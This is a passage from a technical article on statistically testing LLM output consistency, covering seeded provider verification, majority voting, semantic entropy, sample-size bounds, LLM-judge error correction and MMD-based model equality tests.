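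A fixed seed makes each response repeatable but does not make the model's answer more certain. With a fixed seed, the model in the running example might answer "No" to the original wording every time, even though 87% of seeds would give "Yes". Someone who tests only one seed would find a self-agreement of 1 and learn almost nothing about the output distribution.

A shared seed is useful for checking a provider. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a method for customers who have a trusted copy of the model and want to know whether the provider is really running it:

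1. The provider generates a response with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole response through the trusted copy, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the winning token $\hat t$.
4. The verifier measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls short of the winner and averages this over many tokens, after capping extreme values.

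The shortfall at one position is

$$(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ its noise and $T$ the temperature. It is zero when the tokens match. The verifier always works from the provider's own text, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the comparison at later ones, as it would if the two sides generated their texts separately.

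With honest providers, over 98% of tokens matched, so by the coupling lemma the average total variation distance between the provider's and the trusted copy's next-token distributions was below 0.02. A provider that cheats may also match most of the time, since models with small faults often produced the same token as the trusted copy in more than 95% of positions. The test therefore has to accumulate evidence over many tokens. It could distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the correct one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler faults took thousands.

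Karvonen and colleagues also tested a simple form of cheating, in which a provider runs a compressed model and adjusts the temperature until its tokens have the right average log-probability. This passed a check based on that average, but DiFR detected it because the shared seed leaves few acceptable tokens at each position. Tests that compare samples without a shared seed, such as Model Equality Testing, accept any text that fits the right distribution.

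The method needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models. The provider must also reveal how it samples and accept a seed. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise to share, and anyone with the weights can check whether the provider chose the top token, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary differences between GPU types were large enough that the standard version of the test missed a temperature of 1.1 used in place of 1.0.

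### Three meanings of self-consistency

Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean three things. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, it means that equivalent prompts produce equivalent outputs, the requirement discussed so far. It is also the name of a method that Xuezhi Wang and others proposed in 2022, which samples several responses to one prompt and returns the most common answer. In work on detecting errors, it often means the rate at which repeated answers agree, which researchers use to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

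A model can be consistent by one definition and not the other. If it answers "Yes" or "No" by a coin flip, whatever the wording, it has the same output distribution for every wording, but its repeated answers agree only half the time and a vote among them is also a coin flip.

### Majority voting replaces a distribution by its mode

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the 2022 method as follows. Software samples a number of chains of reasoning at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answer from each and counts:

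$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[a_i = a].$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

With enough independent samples, the vote returns the mode, the answer class with the highest probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, between two answers, the probability that the vote picks a given one tends to 1 if it is the more probable, to 0 if it is the less probable, and to one half if they are tied. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) bounds how fast this happens. If there are $k$ possible answers and the mode leads the next most probable answer by a margin $\gamma$, then $n$ votes return the mode with probability at least

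$$1-(k-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

In the running example, the original wording has a margin of $0.870 - 0.130 = 0.74$. With 11 votes, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.951, and the exact figure is 0.9988. If "Yes" had a probability of only 0.52, the margin would be 0.04, and even 1,001 votes would guarantee only 0.55, though the exact probability would be about 0.90. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly notes that when the true distribution is nearly flat, the most common answer in a small group of samples can jump randomly from one answer to another.

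The vote has its own output distribution, which puts nearly all the probability on the mode once there are enough votes. Software that votes separately on two wordings therefore has a different pair agreement from software that returns single samples:

| Probability of "Yes" under the two wordings | 1 vote each | 11 votes each | 101 votes each | 1,001 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.870 and 0.948 | 0.832 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
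| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.451 | 0.184 |

In the running example, 11 votes remove almost all contradictions. In the second row, the two output distributions are closer, with a total variation distance of 0.04 instead of 0.078, but voting makes the answers conflict more often. Each extra vote makes the first wording more likely to return "Yes" and the second more likely to return "No", so agreement eventually falls to zero.

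### Equal modes as a third criterion

With enough votes, two prompts get the same majority answer exactly when they have the same mode. Having the same mode is a third criterion for consistency, weaker than both exact distributional equality and high pair agreement. Two prompts with equal distributions have the same mode, provided there is no tie, and so do two prompts whose pair agreement is above one half, as shown earlier for independent draws.

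Neither implication works in reverse. If "Yes" has probability 0.99 under one wording and 0.51 under the other, the modes are equal, but the total variation distance is 0.48 and single answers sampled under each wording agree only 51% of the time. With many possible answers, agreement can be lower still. Suppose that, under both wordings, one answer has probability 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each. Two single answers match less than 10% of the time. A vote over 200 sampled answers returns the leading answer with probability at least 0.98, so two such votes agree at least 96% of the time.

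The modes can also differ when the distributions are almost identical. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.501 under one wording and 0.499 under the other, the total variation distance is only 0.002, but the modes differ. When the total variation distance is $d$, a change of wording can lower the leading answer's probability by at most $d$ and raise another answer's by at most $d$, so the modes must be equal if the margin $\gamma$ is greater than $2d$. In the running example, the margin of 0.74 is far above $2d = 0.156$.

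This criterion suits a product that always returns a voted answer. Identifying the mode with statistical confidence is a separate problem, and it is hardest when the mode's margin over the runner-up is small.

### What voting and greedy decoding hide

Greedy decoding, like voting, hides how close the alternatives were. It also may not return the mode, because it does not add up the probabilities of different phrasings or chains of reasoning that lead to the same answer, as the earlier example with "No", "Yes" and "Correct" showed. Comparing greedy outputs and comparing modes can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same two prompts are consistent.

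Both methods also hide rare answers. Suppose a single sample from a model gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.05. A vote of 11 samples returns that answer only about six times in a million. Voting therefore greatly reduces the danger if every user receives the voted answer, but it conceals the danger if a developer tests the model with votes and then gives users single samples.

The vote also converges on the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from selection, the choice of one answer to return. Coverage keeps rising with more samples, but the accuracy of a vote is limited by the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, a limit the paper calls the modal ceiling. The paper reports that the vote settles within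 a few dozen samples.

More votes can reduce accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites earlier work that showed how a mixture of easy and hard questions causes this. Suppose a model answers half of a set of yes/no questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.45. Accuracy is 67.5% with one vote and rises to 69.9% with five, because the easy questions improve faster than the hard ones get worse. It then falls to about 58% with 101 votes and approaches 50% as more votes are added. The statement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples is therefore not true in general.

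*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that identical records of right and wrong responses can lead to different voting accuracy, because the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If four of nine responses are correct, the vote fails when the other five all give the same wrong answer and succeeds when they give five different ones. Evaluating voting from saved data therefore requires the number of responses in each answer class.

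### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A vote discards the spread of the answers, while methods for estimating confidence use it. The best known is semantic entropy, which resembles the cluster entropy that Raj and colleagues computed. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, software samples several responses, groups those that entail one another and computes

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of responses in group $k$. A high value is a warning that the model may be making its answer up.

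In the running example, the expected shares give an entropy of 0.56 bits for the original wording and 0.29 bits for the other, so the same question looks almost twice as uncertain in the original wording. Equal distributions have equal entropies, but different distributions can too. For example, a prompt that gets "Yes" with probability 0.87 has the same entropy as one that gets "No" with probability 0.87.

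The grouping step can affect the result, as with Raj and colleagues' clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that compares each new response with one representative of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. When the matches are not transitive, the entropy can therefore depend on the order of the responses.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tried to state and test the assumption behind such methods. They give three versions:

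- Sim-Correct: correct responses are more similar to other correct responses than incorrect responses are.
- Sim-Separate: correct responses resemble one another more than incorrect responses do.
- Sim-Any: correct responses are more similar to all the other responses than incorrect ones are.

For each version of the hypothesis, they collect two sets of similarity scores and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean is higher in the set for correct responses. The test can cover a single question, a group of questions or a whole dataset. Across eight datasets for question answering, summarization and database queries, the hypothesis often held. They consider Sim-Any the most useful version because software can score a response by its average similarity to all the others, without knowing which are correct.

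If similarity means "same answer class", the expected value of this score is the probability of the response's answer. In the running example, a "Yes" to the original wording has an expected score of 0.870 and a "No" has 0.130. The average over responses is the prompt's self-agreement.

The Sim-Any hypothesis can hold for a question on which a vote returns the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.40, and five other wrong answers have 0.05 each. On average, a correct response matches 35% of other responses, while an incorrect one matches only about 27%, because the rare wrong answers lower the average. The vote converges on the wrong answer that has probability 0.40, which also has the highest score. This can't happen with only two possible answers, because the hypothesis then holds exactly when the correct answer is the more probable one.

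Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models each question from a four-option benchmark ten times and labelled a question "SURE" if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. Whether a question gets this label depends partly on chance. In the running example, the question would get it in about 62% of sets of ten answers with the original wording and about 91% with the reworded prompt.

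At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B Instruct was "SURE" on 79% of questions and right on 73% of those, compared with an average accuracy of 64.5% on all questions. At a temperature of 1.0, it was "SURE" on only 50% and right on 86% of them. Agreement at the higher temperature was a stronger sign of correctness, but it covered fewer questions. For Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, agreement gave almost no indication of correctness. At the lower temperature, it was "SURE" on 99% of questions and repeated a wrong answer on 29% of all questions.

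Semantic entropy has the same limitation. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that the score depends only on the model's own output distribution. If a model answers two questions with certainty and gets only one right, the entropy is zero for both. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original result as showing that semantic entropy detects a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations.

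*BEACON* (2026) reports a score of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and up to 0.825 for a competing detector that combines it with 30 other signals. The detector's developers ran these tests on their own benchmark and had an interest in the result, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other data.

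## What it costs to check agreement

The pair agreement of 0.832 in the running example came from known probabilities. Someone who can only send prompts and read responses has to estimate it. The simplest way is to sample one response to each wording and record whether the two fall in the same answer class, which happens with probability equal to the pair agreement $A$. Repeating this with fresh responses is like tossing a biased coin, so the number of pairs needed depends on the precision wanted, not on how many possible responses the model has.

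### Precision and confidence

Any estimate from a finite sample can be wrong through bad luck, so statisticians attach a confidence level to it. A method has 95% confidence if, over many repeated experiments, at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a guarantee for every possible $A$. If $\hat A$ is the share of matches among $n$ independent pairs, then

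$$P\big(|\hat A - A| \ge h\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2nh^2}.$$

The right-hand side falls to 0.05 when $n = \ln(40)/(2h^2)$. Estimating agreement to within 0.05 therefore takes 738 pairs, or 1,476 responses. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445 pairs.

Hoeffding's bound has to hold even in the worst case, an agreement rate of one half, where the outcomes vary most. For an agreement rate near 0.832, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of 0.05 with about 215 pairs.

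### Certifying that disagreement is rare

Often the aim is to decide whether a model stays within a limit, such as two wordings disagreeing less than 1% of the time. The test can err by passing a model that breaks the limit or by failing one that respects it. The names for these errors vary. Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, use "Type I" for failing a system that meets its requirement, but in a test that starts by assuming the requirement is broken, Type I means a false pass.

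The test that needs the fewest pairs passes only if every pair matches. If the true disagreement rate is 1% or more, the probability that all $n$ pairs match is at most $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 299$. So if all 299 pairs match, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's bound would require about 15,000 pairs for the same conclusion because it doesn't account for the low variance of the outcomes when nearly all pairs match.

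The 5% limits only the chance of a false pass. A model that disagrees 0.5% of the time is well within the allowed rate, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 agreeing pairs. A model that disagrees 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. Allowing one disagreement raises the required number of pairs to 473 and the second model's chance of passing to 92%. The tester has to choose between these plans before sampling, because restarting after each failure will eventually produce 299 agreeing pairs from almost any model. Without restarts, the running example could not pass any such test, because high agreement requires nearly fixed answers.

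### Exact intervals and the Lumos language

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the coin-tossing model. Its lower end is the agreement rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many matches as observed, and its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. For 166 matches in 200 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.88, while Hoeffding's bound gives 0.73 to 0.93. Putting disagreement below 1% takes 368 pairs with no mismatches, compared with 299 for a one-sided bound, because the two-sided interval allows only half of the 5% error probability in each direction.

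*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) is a programming language built around such intervals. A Lumos program describes how to draw a random prompt, send it to a model and reduce the result to a yes or no. The software runs the program $n$ times and computes the interval. One program asks a model to complete a sentence about a male engineer and the same sentence about a female engineer. Both prompts start with the same random prefix, which is meant to provoke bias. A classifier then judges whether the two responses align. This tests pair agreement, with a change of gender instead of a paraphrase, and the program specifies 1,000 samples.

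In another test, with 200 samples per condition, the researchers asked models that accept images whether a right turn was possible in simulated street scenes where it always was. Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered correctly in 6.0% of scenes with heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). In clear weather, the interval was 78% to 88%. For a difference that large, 200 samples are more than enough.

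The guarantee depends on every run being independent and following the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that outside tools, including judges, keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. A cached response would make runs dependent, and a provider's update to a model midway through the test would change the distribution. Suzuki saw labels change from one day to the next, which suggests that such updates can happen.

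A certificate also covers only the sampling settings used, so someone who changes them cannot rely on it. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether two small models would avoid revealing private email addresses when attacked. With one response per prompt at the default settings, the interval for the probability of a safe response was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. They then used a tool that bounds this probability across everything a model could generate, and the average bounds for Qwen-3 (4B) were 0.52 to 0.76.

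### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed sample uses more pairs than necessary when the answer is obvious early. But computing an ordinary 95% interval after every pair, and stopping as soon as it looks favourable, pushes the error rate above 5%. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows checking after every pair without inflating the error rate. Wang and colleagues adapted it to HyperPCTL\* by counting outcomes for tuples of runs, which here are pairs of responses.

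Suppose the requirement is that agreement exceeds a threshold $p$. No finite sample can reliably separate an agreement just above $p$ from one just below it, so the tester chooses a half-width $\varepsilon$ and assumes that the true value lies outside the band from $p-\varepsilon$ to $p+\varepsilon$. This is the indifference region. The test compares how well its two ends explain the data. After $N$ pairs with $T$ matches, it computes

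$$\Lambda = T\,\ln\frac{p+\varepsilon}{p-\varepsilon} + (N-T)\,\ln\frac{1-p-\varepsilon}{1-p+\varepsilon}.$$

To keep both error rates at or below $\alpha$, the tester stops with a pass when $\Lambda$ exceeds $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, stops with a fail when $\Lambda$ drops below $-\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, and otherwise draws another pair.

With a threshold of 0.9, a half-width of 0.03 and error rates of 5%, the limits are ±2.94. Each match adds 0.067 to $\Lambda$ and each mismatch subtracts 0.619, so one mismatch outweighs nine matches. The test ends early if the first five pairs are all mismatches, or if the first 45 are all matches. In the running example, $\Lambda$ falls by about 0.049 per pair on average, and the model fails the test after an average of 60 to 73 pairs. A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 260 pairs.

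The advantage shrinks near the threshold. If the true agreement were exactly 0.9, the test would need more than 200 pairs on average, some runs would need far more, and the test could return either verdict. The error guarantee does not apply inside the indifference region.

Narrowing the region also increases the number of samples needed. With a half-width of 0.003, the running example would take about 640 pairs. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, detecting a violation of noninterference in a program with 20 threads took about 770 samples with a half-width of 0.01 and about 7,600 with 0.001. Those tests compared two probabilities with each other, not one probability with a threshold, but the number of samples grew in the same way.

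Das and Prabhakar propose a Bayesian test that starts from a prior distribution over the unknown probability. For formulas without nesting, it does not need the assumption about the indifference region. In simulations of robots moving on a grid, it used fewer samples than their implementation of the sequential test. An agreement extremely close to the threshold would still be hard to classify, because the data look almost the same whether it is just above or just below.

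A nested requirement, such as that most first answers are likely to be confirmed, takes more work to check. A tester has to run an inner test for each first answer and allow for errors in those tests when computing the outer result. If answers are grouped into classes and the inner threshold is above one half, two simple tests are enough because, as shown earlier, the requirement then reduces to one answer being probable enough under each prompt.

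### One pair of responses for each question

Most benchmarks contain many questions, so a tester can draw a new prompt pair at random for each pair of responses. Each outcome is still a yes or no, so the sample sizes above still apply, but the tester now estimates the average agreement over the distribution of prompt pairs.

This average can hide large differences between questions. If every question has an agreement of 0.75, about three quarters of the outcomes will be matches. The same is true if half the questions have an agreement of 1 and the other half 0.5. With one outcome per question, the data have the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis can tell them apart. Similarly, 299 matches on 299 random questions are compatible with a model that always contradicts itself on 0.9% of questions.

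One outcome gives almost no information about agreement on a single question. After one match in one pair, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that question's agreement rate runs from 0.025 to 1. To certify that each of 100 prompt pairs disagrees less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence in all 100 claims together, a tester can allow each claim a 0.05% chance of error. That takes 757 response pairs per prompt pair with no disagreements, or 75,700 in total, compared with 299 to certify that the average disagreement rate is below 1%.

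Sampling two responses per question is the most efficient way to estimate average agreement across questions with a fixed number of responses. More responses to the same question reduce only the error from randomness in the model's answers, while new questions also reduce the error from an unrepresentative sample of questions. This assumes that new questions are easy to produce. If people have to write and check each paraphrase, it may be better to sample several responses for each.

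### Why reused responses add little

With $r$ responses to each of two prompts, a tester can compare every response to one with every response to the other, which gives $r^2$ pairs. They are not independent. If one response to the original wording is "No", nearly all the $r$ pairs that include it will disagree at once. Averaging over all $r^2$ pairs still gives the right value in expectation, with variance

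$$\frac{1}{r^2}\Big[A(1-A) + (r-1)(v_p + v_q)\Big].$$

Each response to the first prompt has some probability of matching a random response to the second. Here $v_p$ is the variance of that probability across responses to the first prompt, and $v_q$ is the same quantity with the prompts swapped.

In the running example, $v_p$ is 0.091 and $v_q$ is 0.027. With 100 responses per prompt, the 10,000 pairs estimate agreement about as precisely as 119 independent pairs would. Matching each response with one partner gives 100 independent pairs from the same responses, so the other 9,900 comparisons increase the effective number of independent pairs by 19%. A tester who treated the 10,000 pairs as independent would report an interval about nine times too narrow.

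The gain from reusing responses can be larger. If the model picks uniformly from the same 100 answers for both wordings, every response has the same 1% chance of matching, so $v_p$ and $v_q$ are zero and the variance is the same as for $r^2$ independent pairs. Reuse therefore helps most when answers are spread evenly and least when one answer dominates.

The comparisons also cost money if a language model judges them. Measuring pairwise similarity takes one call for each of the 10,000 pairs, but sorting the 200 responses into answer classes takes only 200 calls, after which software can count the matches.

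### Correcting for a judge's errors

More samples narrow the interval around the match rate that a judge reports, which may differ from the true one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge accepts a true match (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a true mismatch (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study judges that mark responses as correct or incorrect, and their formulas carry over to matches. The expected measured rate is

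$$m = (q_0+q_1-1)\,A + (1-q_0).$$

The earlier example had a judge that misses 5% of matches and accepts 2% of mismatches, which lowers an agreement of 0.832 to about 0.794. Solving the equation for $A$ recovers it:

$$A = \frac{m+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.794-0.02}{0.93} \approx 0.832 .$$

Judge errors are especially harmful to zero-failure tests. With this judge, even a model that never contradicts itself would pass all 299 comparisons only about twice in ten million attempts. With a judge that accepts every pair, every model would pass.

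The correction requires $q_0$ and $q_1$, which testers estimate from pairs that people have labelled. The number of labelled pairs therefore limits precision, however many pairs the judge rates. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$ and a measured rate of 0.3, an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labelled examples even if the judge has rated unlimited data. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding the rest where they narrow the interval most.

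In the running example, 200 randomly chosen human-labelled pairs would include about 166 matches. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 0.03 with these labels, no matter how many pairs the judge rates. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 0.05. A good judge therefore helps only modestly unless people label more pairs.

A poor judge can make the correction useless. The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured values of $J$ from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges on answers to mathematics and biology questions. At 0.09, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of about 0.11 in the corrected one.

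The same judge can also be much better on one model's answers than on another's. In biology, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for two models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. He studied accuracy, but the algebra is the same for agreement. A comparison of two models' consistency should therefore use labeled pairs from both.

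### Certifying a prompt's most common answer

Products that return a majority vote need a different certificate, namely that a given answer class is the mode. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, give a sequential test for this. The user names a target answer $r$ before sampling and sets a limit $\alpha$ on the probability of wrongly certifying it. The test then draws responses until both of these conditions hold:

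- **The target is far enough ahead of the runner-up.** The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it on every draw. After $N_r$ target answers and $N_a$ answers of class $a$, the gambler has $(1+\lambda)^{N_r}(1-\lambda)^{N_a}$. If $r$ is no more probable than $a$, the bets have no advantage, and the money ever reaches $3/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/3$. The test requires it to reach that level against the runner-up.
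- **No unseen answer could be the mode.** A lower bound on the target's probability has to exceed an upper bound on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. With $\alpha=0.05$, the upper bound is about 0.24 after 20 responses and 0.07 after 100.

The two bounds in the second condition each fail with probability at most $\alpha/3$, so the total error is at most $\alpha$ no matter when the user stops. The list of possible answers can be unknown or infinite.

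For the original wording in the running example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.74. With this value, the gambler's money takes about 14 responses on average to reach 60, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.05$. The best value depends on the unknown probabilities, so the actual test averages over several values of $\lambda$ and needs somewhat more responses. If "Yes" had a probability of only 0.52, the test would need about 5,100 responses even with the best $\lambda$.

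Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of responses grows roughly as $1/\gamma^2 + 1/p_r$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ is the mode's margin and $p_r$ its probability. The number of possible answers doesn't appear in this expression. They also prove that no test with the same guarantee can use far fewer responses unless $p_r$ is very small.

In simulations, CITE never certified a wrong answer. On a clinical benchmark with Qwen3-30B, it certified the mode at least 98% of the time after an average of about 12 responses, while a standard method with a fixed sample size reached 11% with 256 or more. An earlier sequential test requires the target to beat all other answers combined. On hard science questions, where one of the models gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many modes as that test with a budget of 1,024 responses. When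 two answers were nearly tied, all the methods rarely certified an answer.

The guarantee does not cover a target chosen by looking at the same responses used to test it. Ota and colleagues leave open how to allow such a choice without losing efficiency, but a user can choose the target from a small pilot sample and test it on fresh responses.

To certify that two wordings share a mode, a user can run the test on both with the same target and require both to succeed. Each test can use the full 5% error rate. If the target is not the unique mode for both wordings, then the test for at least one of them succeeds with probability at most 5%, so both succeed with probability at most 5%.

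## What it costs to check that output distributions match

Unlike checking agreement, checking that output distributions are equal generally takes more work as the number of answer classes grows, because the probability of each class must match. It takes the least work with two classes, because a single probability then describes each distribution.

### Two possible answers

A two-sample test takes a set of responses to each prompt and rejects equality if the sets differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. Its level is the probability that it rejects when the distributions are equal, and testers usually set this at 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ by a stated amount. If the two prompts give "Yes" with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is their average, a test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

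$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

responses per prompt. For 0.870 and 0.948 that is 213 per prompt, or 426 in all. With only 50 per prompt, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. This is why the reworded Fisher prompt looked much like the control when Acharyya and colleagues used small samples.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of responses needed, and detecting a gap of 0.01 around 0.9 takes about 14,000 responses per prompt. A gap near 1 takes fewer responses to detect than an equal gap around 0.9, because answers vary less when they are nearly certain. For example, the gap between 0.974 and 0.996 is 3.5 times smaller than the one in the running example, but the formula gives about 480 responses, only 2.2 times as many.

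These figures are for one pair of prompts. With 100 pairs, a tester can again keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by running each test at the 0.05% level. If every pair had the gap in the running example, 80% power on each pair at that level would take about 507 responses per prompt, or 101,400 in total.

### Many possible answers

With many classes, a test has to find a difference without knowing which answers to look at. Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant worked out the cost in 2014, in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*. To distinguish equal distributions over $k$ classes from distributions at least $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation distance, the number of samples has to grow as

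$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\; \frac{k^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

up to constant factors. Some test achieves this rate for every pair of distributions, and no test can do better in the worst case. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two expressions are:

| Number of classes | $k^{1/2}/\varepsilon^2$ | $k^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 100 | 316 |
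| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 215,000 |

Because of the constants, these are not sample sizes to use in practice, but they illustrate the growth. Going from ten classes to a million multiplies the number of samples needed by about 680.

The number of classes matters because it affects how often answers repeat. In the earlier example, where a model picks a whole number from 1 to 100 under one wording and from 101 to 200 under the other, 30 responses per prompt are enough to detect the difference. They form 900 pairs across the two prompts. About nine of those pairs would match if both wordings drew from the same 100 numbers, but none can match when the ranges don't overlap.

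If the two ranges each contained 500,000 numbers, 30 responses per prompt would almost never contain a repeated number, within a prompt or across the two. A tester who knew nothing about the numbers beforehand would then see 60 different answers whether the distributions were equal or did not overlap.

Comparing distributions over whole strings takes far more samples. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 16 billion two-token strings, and the rate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 140 million samples. For 50-token strings, the number of samples has more than 170 digits.

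Real output distributions are much more concentrated than the worst case because usually only a few tokens are likely at each step. But even a fairly predictable 100-token response can have a probability of only 0.00003. If no response to either prompt is more probable than that, sampling 100 responses per prompt gives fewer than one exact match on average among the 19,900 pairs. Practical tests therefore compare responses by something coarser than exact string equality, average over many prompts, or use more information than the text.

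### Scoring similarity instead of exact matches

One approach scores how similar two responses are instead of checking whether they match exactly. Statisticians call the score a kernel if it works like a dot product between the two responses' lists of features. As with embeddings, the three-term identity then gives the squared distance between the prompts' average features. This squared distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), though some authors use that name for the unsquared distance.

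*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the MMD to check whether a company serving a model has altered it, for example by storing the weights less precisely or watermarking the output. It compares the company's responses with those of a trusted copy. The same test can compare one model's responses to two wordings of a prompt.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that scores 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise can detect any difference with enough samples, but it relies on some strings repeating. Another universal kernel compares every substring of the two responses, which takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If each word is a token, "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Friday" match at four of five positions, so the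 kernel can measure similarity even when no response repeats.

This position kernel can't detect every difference. Suppose one prompt produces "hot coffee" or "iced tea" with equal probability, and another produces "hot tea" or "iced coffee". The two prompts never give the same response, so their total variation distance is 1. But each word has the same probability at each position under both prompts, so the MMD with this kernel is zero. The kernel is also sensitive to harmless shifts, since adding "Well," to the start of a response moves every later token to a new position.

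To find out how large an MMD chance alone could produce, the tester can use a permutation test:

1. Compute the MMD between the two sets of responses.
2. Pool the responses, shuffle them and divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the MMD for the shuffled sets, and repeat this many times.
4. Report the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the original. This is the p-value, and the test rejects equality if it is below 0.05.

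If the distributions are equal, the labels carry no information. The original division is then no more likely than any other to give an extreme value, so the false-alarm rate stays within 5% at any sample size. But very small samples can make rejection impossible. Six responses, three per prompt, can be split into two labelled sets of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the sets leaves the MMD unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

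In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to have models continue Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. They compared original models with compressed and watermarked versions. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test using the position kernel had a median power of 77.4%. It had much less power to detect the mildest change, which was storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32.

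They then audited 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. For one flagged service from Perplexity, the estimated MMD from the original Llama 3 8B was 0.03, about the same as the MMD between the original Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The services from Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

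No kernel is best for every purpose. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, built permutation tests from several measures of difference, including total variation distance, and found that none was consistently the most powerful. The MMD suits smooth changes across a whole distribution, while other measures are better at finding a change confined to a small part of it, such as a rare dangerous answer.

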